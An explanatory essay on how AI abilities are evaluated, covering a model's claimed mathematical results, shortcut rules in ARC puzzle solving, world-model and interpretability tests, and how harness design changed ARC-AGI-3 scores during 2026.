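The problem concerns operators, which are rules for moving every point in a space. One example is rotating ordinary three-dimensional space about a vertical axis. This moves most points, but points on the axis stay on the axis, and points in the horizontal plane through the centre stay in that plane. The axis and the plane are called invariant subspaces. Hilbert spaces have lengths and angles like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions. The problem is whether every bounded operator (one that never stretches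 anything by more than some fixed factor) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must have an invariant subspace other than the central point and the whole space. The full statement adds some technical conditions, such as that the subspace must be closed.

Claude solved the invariant subspace problem in the negative by constructing an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. According to *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. The release includes a version in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Go Check Yourself, a site that audits such results, rebuilt the proof independently, and three separate checking programs accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces, which matters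 because mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class.

This is much better evidence of originality than a high DAT score. Claude can't have copied the counterexample from its training data, because nobody had one. The counterexample therefore meets the criterion that Block's argument suggested, that the answer must not have existed before the test began. The proof also establishes its value, which the DAT doesn't measure. The counterexample is a creative product by the usual definition, which requires a product to be both novel and appropriate.

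Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes another case. In August, the company asked an earlier research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. The attempt failed, but in the process Claude proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the relevant points are where they should be if the hypothesis is true, up from the previous best of 41.6 per cent. Claude relied on decades of work by mathematicians, as a human mathematician would have.

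We can learn less from these results about how the model produced them. It may have produced one good idea, or tried a vast number of combinations of known techniques and kept the one that worked. The difference matters only to someone who thinks creativity requires a particular kind of process. Mathematics is also unusual because a model can often check with certainty whether an idea works, which it can't do with a short story.

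The discovery also doesn't validate any of the creativity tests. To establish that the DAT has criterion validity, a researcher would have to show that models with higher scores make more discoveries. One discovery by one model can't show that, whatever the model's score. The word-picking program can't do mathematics at all, yet it averages 94.1 on the DAT, higher than any of the 55 language models. Even if the models that made discoveries had high DAT scores, general capability might explain both.

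A proper study would give many models the tests and the same unsolved problems, then check whether the test scores predicted success better than general capability did. Schapiro and colleagues' comparison with LiveIdeaBench is a small step in this direction, though that benchmark uses language models to judge research ideas without testing whether they work. No creativity test predicted LiveIdeaBench scores after the researchers controlled for general capability. However, with only 20 to 22 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about .56 or more, so a weaker link may exist.

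## Studies of how correct answers were reached

Whether a score on an intelligence test reflects the trait being tested depends on how the agent got its answers. Mathematicians, by contrast, can check that Claude's counterexample is correct without knowing how the model found it. Researchers have studied how models reach their answers by asking them to state the rule behind each one, checking whether the answers are consistent with each other, and examining the computation inside the model.

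### The ARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of 1,000 puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle has a few demonstrations, which are pairs of coloured grids showing a pattern before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change, apply it to a new test grid and draw the result with every cell correct. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. AlexNot, the program without a neural network, attempted ARC's successor, ARC-AGI-2.

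Testers usually give language models the grids as text, with a digit for each colour. Here is an invented puzzle in that format, where 0 is black, 1 is blue, 2 is red, 3 is green and 4 is yellow:

```
Demonstration            Test

1 1 1       0 0 0        3 3 3
0 0 0       0 0 0        0 0 0
4 4 4   →   4 4 4        1 1 1   →   ?
0 0 0       0 0 0        0 0 0
2 2 2       0 0 0        2 2 2
```

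The rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, so the right answer keeps only the blue row in the middle. A real puzzle would have more demonstrations, with objects of various shapes.

Chollet meant the ARC puzzles to require only basic ideas that people have from birth or early childhood, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. He argued that they could measure a humanlike form of fluid intelligence. Beger and colleagues report that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 later scored 88 per cent on one set of 100 puzzles, while people averaged 64 per cent on another set.

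A correct answer doesn't prove that the solver used the intended idea. Odouard and Mitchell (2022) argued in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* that understanding a concept means being able to use it in many different settings. They wrote new puzzles about sameness and progression to test two programs that did well on RAVEN, a set of puzzles modelled on a well-known IQ test. Both concepts had appeared in the programs' training. One program's accuracy fell from 89 per cent on ordinary RAVEN puzzles to 62 per cent on sameness and 68 per cent on progression. The other's fell from 73 per cent to 49 and 44 per cent. Odouard and Mitchell believed the new puzzles were easy for people but hadn't yet checked.

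Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, applied the same idea to ARC. They chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and wrote ten fairly easy puzzles about each. Every puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480.

### Sorting models' rules by hand

Beger and colleagues gave the 480 tasks to o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to produce the finished grid and state its rule in plain words. The models did every task once from text and once from images, both with and without the option of writing and running Python code. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into three classes:

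- **Intended**: the rule captures the concept the designers had in mind.
- **Unintended**: the rule fits the demonstrations but uses some other idea.
- **Incorrect**: the rule doesn't fit the demonstrations.

For comparison, they sorted rules that Moskvichev and colleagues had collected from people. These results are for text with Python, whereas the people worked from images. All scores count only the first attempt.

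| | Correct grids | Of these: intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

On accuracy alone, o3 did slightly better than people, but about 27 per cent of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. o3 gave both a correct grid and an intended rule on 55 per cent of tasks, and people did so on at least 54 per cent. The figure for people would be about 67 per cent if their unclassifiable rules were intended as often as the rest.

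Judging the models by the rules they stated also changes their order. Claude drew 99 fewer correct grids than o3, but it often stated the intended rule and then made a mistake in the grid, which o3 rarely did. Counting correct and incorrect grids together, the published percentages imply that o3 and Claude each stated the intended rule on about 57 per cent of the tasks, and Gemini on 46 per cent. The 20-point gap in accuracy between o3 and Claude would therefore have badly misled a tester who wanted to know which of them recognised the designers' concepts more often.

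With images, accuracy was misleading in the opposite direction:

| Images, with Python | Correct grids | Intended rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |

Gemini solved hardly any of the puzzles, but it stated the intended rule on nearly a quarter of them. Beger and colleagues found visual errors, such as misjudging the size of a grid or putting an object slightly out of place, in 49 per cent of o3's answers and 77 per cent of Gemini's. Without Python, o3's accuracy on images was only 5.6 per cent. Python probably helped because o3 could use it to run image-processing software. These low scores therefore reflect, in large part, how well the models could read the images.

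### Removing objects by colour code

One ConceptARC puzzle has the same rule as the invented puzzle above. Working from text, Claude produced the intended rule, which is to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes from smallest to largest, order shapes of equal size by colour code, and remove the first two.

In the invented demonstration, all three objects have three cells, so the result of Gemini's rule depends on their colour codes. The rule correctly removes colours 1 and 2 and keeps 4. In the test grid it again removes 1 and 2, but there 2 is at the bottom and 1 is in the middle, so it wrongly keeps the green row at the top instead of the blue one. Gemini's grid for the real puzzle was also wrong.

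The colour codes are arbitrary. If the tester had swapped the codes for blue and yellow, Gemini's rule would have failed even on the invented demonstration, while the intended rule would still have worked.

Other shortcuts are harder to expose. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, the intended solution was to find the shape at the bottom of the pile. Claude instead looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, since a partly covered shape has fewer visible cells. This rule gives the right answer on all three test grids. More test grids of the same kind would not have exposed the shortcut, but a slightly different design would have.

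"Unintended" means only that a rule differs from the designers' concept. As with the series 2, 4, 6, 8, the designers expect the simplest rule that fits, but which rule seems simplest may depend on what the solver sees. Someone looking at coloured shapes would not think to put the colours in numerical order, but a solver looking at digits would find it an obvious thing to try. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given digits might take the same shortcuts, and that nobody has tested this. Their results are good evidence against the claim that a high ARC score shows humanlike abstraction, but weaker evidence that the models reason badly.

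### Whether the stated rule is the one the model used

The study relies on the models' own accounts, but a model could solve a puzzle one way and describe another. The small model that learned to always choose option A, for example, often worked out the right number in writing but did not use it. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid followed from the model's stated rule. The two matched in 92 to 98 per cent of the text tasks they could judge, and in 94 to 97 per cent of the image tasks.

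This check rules out explanations that have nothing to do with the answer. It doesn't establish that the rule produced the grid, because different rules can produce the same grid. If a model removes the right two objects, its grid matches the intended rule and may also match a colour-sorting rule. The check can distinguish between two rules only on tasks where they give different grids.

A separate experiment avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on explanations. Beger and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the public ARC puzzles in their usual form, and again with each digit replaced by a symbol such as "!" or "&". Average accuracy over two runs fell from 79 to 65 per cent on the first version of ARC and from 23 to 15 per cent on the second. The model may have been using numerical shortcuts, or it may process grids of digits more accurately because it was trained on so many. Either way,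 its usual score depends partly on a notation that is supposed to be irrelevant.

The researchers classified the rules fairly consistently. When four of them independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs agreed 85 per cent of the time on average. The models were less consistent. Each model attempted 48 tasks three times, and its rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55 per cent of cases. The percentage of rules in each class therefore describes how often a model produces that kind of rule, and the model may not have one settled way of solving a given puzzle.

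The human data have larger gaps. Moskvichev and colleagues asked people for a rule only after a correct answer, so the rules behind wrong answers are unknown. They also excluded 55 of 482 participants for giving empty or nonsensical explanations, which was a reasonable way to remove people who weren't trying but may make people look more articulate than they are. People do misread puzzles in systematic ways. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people and found that those who got a puzzle wrong often drew the same wrong grid.

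Beger and colleagues didn't collect rules from newer models, which score far higher on ARC-AGI-2 than GPT-5.2 did. Those models may use the intended concepts more often, but we can't tell from their scores alone.

### Good directions without a coherent map

Researchers can also check whether an agent's answers are consistent with a single picture of the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues did this with taxi routes in Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained language models from scratch on sequences that give a starting point, a destination and then each turn as a compass direction. The training data included no map. For new journeys, 96 to 99 per cent of the routes the models produced were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 per cent of the time.

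These results seem to show that the models had worked out the street plan, but a legal next move can be very weak evidence of this. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

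They therefore devised two stricter tests:

1. Two different routes can lead to the same intersection with the same destination ahead. A model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both.
2. If two routes lead to different situations, some continuation is legal after one and not after the other. The model should be able to tell which.

| Routes used in training | Next turn legal | Same situation recognised | Distinguishing continuations found |
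|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with varying street lengths | about 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | about 100% | 50% | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the routes of the model trained on random journeys. The map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Occasional errors in the routes alone don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

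In a practical test, the researchers introduced detours by giving each turn the model chose a 1 per cent chance of being replaced with another legal turn. The share of valid routes from the model trained on shortest journeys fell from 99 to 69 per cent. Its training routes averaged just under 40 turns, so roughly a third of journeys would include at least one detour. That is close to the share that failed, which suggests that almost any detour was enough to make the model produce an invalid route.

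Some of that model's low marks on the stricter tests may instead result from its training on shortest routes. The tests count a turn as accepted only if the model gives it a probability above 1 per cent, and a model trained this way may give less than that to a legal turn that leads the wrong way. The failures after detours are better evidence, because there the model had to find a route from wherever the detour left it.

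The model trained on random journeys coped much better. It still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when half its turns could be replaced, even though it recognised the same situation only half the time and its implied map was incoherent. An agent can evidently be robust without a fully coherent map. Whether it has the trait depends on whether the tester wants to measure the ability to navigate the city or accurate knowledge of its streets.

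Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in general-purpose models of the time. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it usually gave different answers for each set about which further clues were possible.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that predicts orbits has learned the physics behind them. They trained a model on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. On new systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.)

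Under Newton's law, which explains the orbits, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. A model that had learned this law should be able to apply it to a new problem after a few examples. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained the model further to predict forces, then used software to search for the formula that best described its predictions.

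Repeating the search on five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times when it was run on a simple method that started with the true masses and positions, so the failure was not due to the search.

Johannes Kepler predicted orbits very accurately in the seventeenth century by treating them as ellipses, decades before Newton explained them. Likewise, the model's accuracy is excellent evidence that it can predict orbits but hardly any evidence that it has learned why planets move as they do.

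Vafa and colleagues took models that almost always made legal moves in the board game Othello and trained them further to report the whole board. Even when the reported board was wrong, the legal moves on it were frequently the same as those on the real board. The models seem to have often kept track of only as much of the position as they needed to choose the next move.

In a smaller experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the orbits of five planets, with the force at ten points on each, and asked them to predict the force at the remaining points. Most of the answers were poor. But the instructions called the numbers "outcomes" and didn't mention force, so the models may have been able to apply Newton's law without recognising that the question was about it.

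### Looking inside the model

All these studies infer a model's methods from its output. Researchers can also examine the numbers that a neural network computes on the way to an answer. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such work should count as model evaluation, because two models can behave identically even if one relies on sound reasoning and the other on fragile shortcuts.

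*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined the orbit model. The model divides each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treats each interval as a separate word, so at the start of training it has no information about which intervals are neighbours. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from the numbers inside a model, to recover each interval's position from the model's internal code for it. They could recover the positions only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86. They argue that a model with such an imprecise representation of space can't calculate distances, and so can't calculate gravity. However, the model might hold positions in a form that a linear probe can't read, which would help to explain why it predicts them so well.

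Liu and colleagues then trained new models that received exact coordinates. One version could use only the last two positions of the planet, and another could use the last 100. The probes found different things in each:

| Quantity | R², two positions | R², 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force of gravity | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The first version seems to calculate forces, as Newton did, and the second to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. The second made more accurate predictions, so anyone who used the score to find the model that had learned the law of gravity would pick the wrong one. Liu and colleagues expect only the Newtonian version to work in situations very unlike its training, but they didn't test this.

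A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. Vafa and colleagues could read the current intersection from their taxi models in 91 to 99 per cent of cases, even though the models had no coherent map. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the force depends only on the planet's distance from the sun, and the models receive the planet's position as input, so a probe could plausibly recover the force fairly well from a model that never used it. Researchers also have to decide in advance what to look for, as they do when they alter an environment to expose a shortcut.

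Borsboom's criterion requires more than the presence of information, because the trait has to cause the score. To test for causes, researchers have to change something inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes four tests for the claim that a particular group of components produces a behaviour. Suppose we think that some group tells a model which object in an ARC grid is at the top:

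1. **Necessity**: switch the group off. The model should get worse at puzzles about top and bottom, and by more than when we switch off equally many components at random.
2. **Sufficiency**: keep the group as it is and replace the activity of everything else with reference values. The model should still behave much as before.
3. **Interchange**: copy the group's activity from a grid with a blue object at the top into a run where the top object is red. The model should now treat the blue object as the top one.
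4. **Specificity**: check that these changes have little effect on unrelated abilities, such as counting.

If the model were really sorting colour codes, the third test should show it, because changing what the model records about the top object wouldn't change which objects it removed. Such results would be much better evidence than a stated rule. But outsiders can't run these tests on o3 or Claude, because the developers keep the models' internal workings private.

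Current methods also often fall short of this standard. Lee and colleagues point out that changing one internal feature may affect several behaviours, or may work on one input and fail on a very similar one. In one case they cite, researchers used a model's chat conversations to identify a feature connected with refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) also warns against generalising an account of a model's mechanism beyond the evidence for it.

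Researchers who look inside a model still need carefully chosen test cases, as Lee and colleagues illustrate with a program that translates English into Spanish. Spanish has different words for male and female doctors, and one neuron in the program makes it choose the male form. Suppose that in the training text every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might then respond to doctors, in which case the program is biased, or to men, in which case the male form is correct. Its activity on the training text is the same either way. Researchers have to test the program on sentences about women who are doctors and men who aren't to tell which it is, just as Langosco and colleagues had to move the coin to find out what the CoinRun agent was pursuing.

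## How leading AI models scored on interactive games without instructions

Outsiders can't examine the inner workings of the leading commercial models, so they judge them mostly by test scores. There is an unusually full record of scores for ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games that come without instructions. Between March and December 2026, the best result by a leading model rose from under 1 per cent to 100 per cent. The models had improved, but testers had also changed the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and may use.

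### Learning a game from nothing

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet co-founded, runs the test. In 2019 Chollet proposed that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how skilled it is at any particular task. By this definition, a program that plays superb chess after millions of practice games is very skilled but may have little intelligence. In its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

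Earlier ARC puzzles gave the solver demonstrations to learn from, but players of ARC-AGI-3 have to gather their own evidence by playing. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action, such as pressing one of up to five keys or clicking on a cell. A model learns from the prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what counts as winning. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game starts with an easy level that introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

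The designers want the games to test four abilities:

- **Exploration**: acting in order to get information.
- **Modelling**: turning observations into a picture of the game that predicts what will happen next.
- **Goal-setting**: working out what to aim for.
- **Planning and execution**: finding a series of actions that reaches the goal, and correcting it when something unexpected happens.

The final score is a single number, so it can't show which of the four abilities a weak player lacks. Players also need to remember what they have learned, but memory isn't one of the four, an omission that later became important.

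### Shortcuts the designers tried to close

The games involve no chance, so a program can win any of them by replaying a winning sequence of moves. The foundation released one that scores 100 per cent on the 25 public games by copying human play. Official scores therefore come from 110 unpublished games. Testers use 55 of them for commercial models, which means sending the games to the companies' computers, and reserve the other 55 for a competition.

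Hiding the games doesn't help much if the public ones closely resemble them. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train it on the solutions. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the earlier ARC puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta. Those are ARC's colour codes, but neither ARC nor the codes appeared in the prompt.

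ARC-AGI-3's designers deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones. They also compared games in pairs, and considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

The test's designers used random play as a baseline and aimed for levels that it would solve at most once in 10,000 attempts. They were more lenient with opening levels, one of which random play solves once in 355 attempts. A slightly more sophisticated program did better than random play and won a trial competition in 2025, scoring 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. It learned which actions tended to change the picture and concentrated on those. The full test uses other games, so this score isn't comparable with later ones, but it suggests that a program could score some points by persistent searching.

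### One level's score

To penalise searching of this kind, the foundation scores players by how many actions they take compared with people:

level score = (human actions ÷ player's actions)²

The human figure is the median number of actions among people who completed the level the first time they saw the game. If it is 10, a model that takes 100 actions scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1 per cent. A model that takes 20 actions scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 10 actions scores 100 per cent. Thinking between moves does not count as an action. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* caps each level's score at 115 per cent. (The technical report's formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132 per cent, but its text also gives 115.)

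Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A model that matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as they do on the fourth and never finishes the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47 per cent.

To save money, official runs stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, because a slower player would earn less than 4 per cent for that level anyway. But players have to complete the levels in order, so a model stopped on the first level gets nothing for the later ones, which carry 14/15 of the marks. The rule could therefore badly underrate a model that explores the first level slowly but would have played the rest well.

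ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported launch scores of 100 per cent for humans and 0.26 per cent for leading AI. The human figure means that at least two people completed each game, while the AI figure is an average that takes efficiency into account. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42 per cent) succeeded. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

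A forum commenter, momom2, accused the designers of choosing a measure that guaranteed a high human score. That seems too harsh, since the foundation published the data that show the difference. But a model that scored 48 per cent would be about level with an ordinary person, and anyone who took the headline literally would think it was only half as good.

### Nine months of scores

The table shows leading models' scores on the hidden games. The March score comes from the technical report, and the June score from Karten's *Continual Harness*. OpenAI reported the July score for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the score for Claude Opus 5 comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* is the source for September, and Faisal reports the results the foundation announced on 4 December.

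| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

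The March figure is higher than the 0.26 per cent in the launch announcement mainly because the foundation changed its scoring in April. It began comparing models with the median person on each level instead of the second-best, and raised the maximum score for each level from 100 to 115 per cent. Suppose the second-best person took 12 actions, the median person 20 and a model 40. The model's score for that level would rise from (12/40)², or 9 per cent, to (20/40)², or 25 per cent.

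This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4's score fell from about 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and an easier comparison can't lower a score. ARC Prize also released new versions of 15 public games along with the new rules, and similar changes to the hidden games might account for the rest. All the models scored close to zero under both sets of rules.

### A model that kept losing its reasoning

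OpenAI doubted the test because the July score didn't match what GPT-5.6 Sol could do elsewhere. The model had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in mathematics, and had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. It had also beaten a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. The ARC-AGI-3 score lacked convergent validity, since it was inconsistent with other evidence of much the same abilities.

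When OpenAI's researchers watched the model play, they found two problems with the harness. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 screens, while people take about 50 actions to complete a single level of one public game.

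The researchers then ran the model on the public games with its reasoning kept and with compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. Since the model and the games were the same, the harness must have caused nearly all of the difference. OpenAI doesn't give separate scores for the two settings, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

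This result casts some doubt on an earlier diagnosis. In the spring, the foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1 per cent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* summarises the findings as faults in the models' reasoning. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 often produced the right hypothesis but didn't settle on it. In one game it identified that objects were mirrored, but kept suggesting that the game might be something like Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

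A model that lost its reasoning after every move might well keep reopening a question it had already answered. Testing whether this explains GPT-5.5's behaviour would require running it again with its reasoning kept. Opus 4.7 had the opposite fault of sticking to a wrong theory, which is harder to explain by lost memory.

### Why ARC Prize reports two scores

According to The Decoder, Chollet replied to OpenAI that he rejected harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every customer could use and that the developer had not designed for ARC-AGI-3. Allowing these settings makes comparisons between companies' models less exact because each company offers different ones, but he thought that was acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

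The foundation now publishes results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features the model's developer designed for it, including retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that the two "answer different evaluation questions". The Standard harness allows direct comparisons between companies, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to win the games with it. The Provider Adapter harness is closer to how customers use the models.

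The foundation ran GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before replying.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort made hardly any difference with the Provider Adapter but a large one with the Standard harness, although there the model scored twice as much with no reasoning as with low effort. This may be because a model with its private reasoning turned off does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. These are single runs, so the exact figures may be partly luck, but the gap between the columns is far too large and consistent to be explained that way.

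The Standard score therefore seems to depend heavily on how well a model writes notes to itself, which is a useful skill but not one of the four abilities the designers set out to test. This dependence can also distort comparisons between models. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra led Gemini 4 Argon by 20 points with the Standard harness but by only 2.5 points with the Provider Adapter. Some narrowing is inevitable near the top of the scale, but a tester who had only the Standard scores would have thought Gemini could earn about half the available marks.

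### Whether the trait belongs to the model or to the whole system

Some harnesses do much more than preserve a model's thoughts. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one that let a model run code to search its history of moves. On a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without the harness and 97.1 per cent with it, which shows that the model could read the screen well enough to win. On another game, it scored 0 per cent both ways. The foundation takes the contrast between the two games as evidence that such harnesses contain strategies suited to the games their builders had seen. If so, a score partly measures the builders' intelligence, as Block said of his table machine.

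In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a more general method, a harness called Schema. It has a model write the rules of each game as a computer program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3 per cent with the official harness and 38.3 per cent with OpenAI's settings.

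The comparison somewhat favours Schema. If the model scored below 80 per cent on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran that game with more reasoning effort and kept the better score. They could also study the public games while building the harness. Even so, the model's weights (the numbers set by training) were the same in all three tests, so the official score was a very poor guide to what the model could do with help.

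Whether that help was fair depends on the trait being measured. Schema instructs the model to form a theory and test it, which is a large part of what the designers mean by modelling, though it doesn't give the rules of any game. A model that uses this method without being told to has shown more of the trait than one that needs the instruction. GPT-6 Astra often seems to have used it unprompted. In its notes it recorded the positions of objects, the controls and multi-step plans in a compact notation of its own. In another harness, where it could run code, it built a maze solver and a program that checked its predictions against the screen.

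These notes are better evidence of modelling than the score is. A model might still write down a theory and act on something else, as with the rules that models stated for ARC puzzles. That is less likely in the Standard harness, where the model's private reasoning disappears after every turn, so the model has to keep a long plan in its notes or work it out again.

Letting a model keep its own reasoning between moves seems the fairest way to compare it with people. The human testers had no notepad and couldn't run code, but they could remember what they had thought on earlier moves. When a harness lets a model run code, the foundation attributes the results to the model and its tools together. An employer choosing an agent may not care about this distinction, because it will use the model with its tools anyway.

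Credit for a score is even harder to assign in the competition. Frieder describes an entry built on a freely downloadable model and run on a single graphics card without internet access. Its agents test ideas with short batches of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The entry scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many design choices rather than any one component. Tufa Labs, the company behind the winning program in the 2025 trial, won the competition with 72.56 per cent. Both results are slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's Standard score, though they come from different hidden games.

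If an agent needs both its model and its harness to succeed, its score can't be divided into a percentage for each. Testers can still measure what each adds by changing one and keeping the other fixed, as OpenAI did. They should therefore report the harness as well as the model with each score. These results fit well with Barack and Jaegle's view that intelligence belongs to an agent and its surroundings together, although the foundation would presumably reply that a general intelligence should depend less on its surroundings.

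### Efficient in actions but not in money

Before the launch, the foundation predicted that AI models would continue to use actions less efficiently than people, needing many more to explore a game even when they could finish it. GPT-6 Astra's results disproved this in September. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. The foundation now says that once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Programs that search by brute force still need far more actions.

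By Chollet's definition, Astra seems to be a more efficient learner than the people who took the test, but the comparison depends on which resource the tester counts. The technical report mentions data, time, computing power and risk, then uses actions as a stand-in for all of them. People would have scored well ahead if the test had counted money. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

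The action count also leaves out everything before the game began. People had spent their lives learning about objects and space, and the model had undergone an enormous amount of training. By September, developers had also had six months to study the public games. A model can't repeat known moves in an unpublished game, but it can still benefit from practice on similar games, and the score doesn't measure how much practice it has had.

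The foundation looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public games with scores on the 55 hidden games it uses for commercial models. A narrower gap may mean that developers' models have been exposed to the hidden games. The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because the foundation has contradicted itself about which set is harder. According to the technical report, the hidden games are much harder, and GPT-5.6 Sol's official scores of 7.8 per cent on the hidden games and 13.3 per cent on the public ones are consistent with that. According to the current testing policy, the public games are harder.

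The foundation said at launch that a perfect score would not prove a system was an AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's result. Its definition of AGI refers to any skill a person can acquire, while the games have fixed rules, definite goals and no chance events. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

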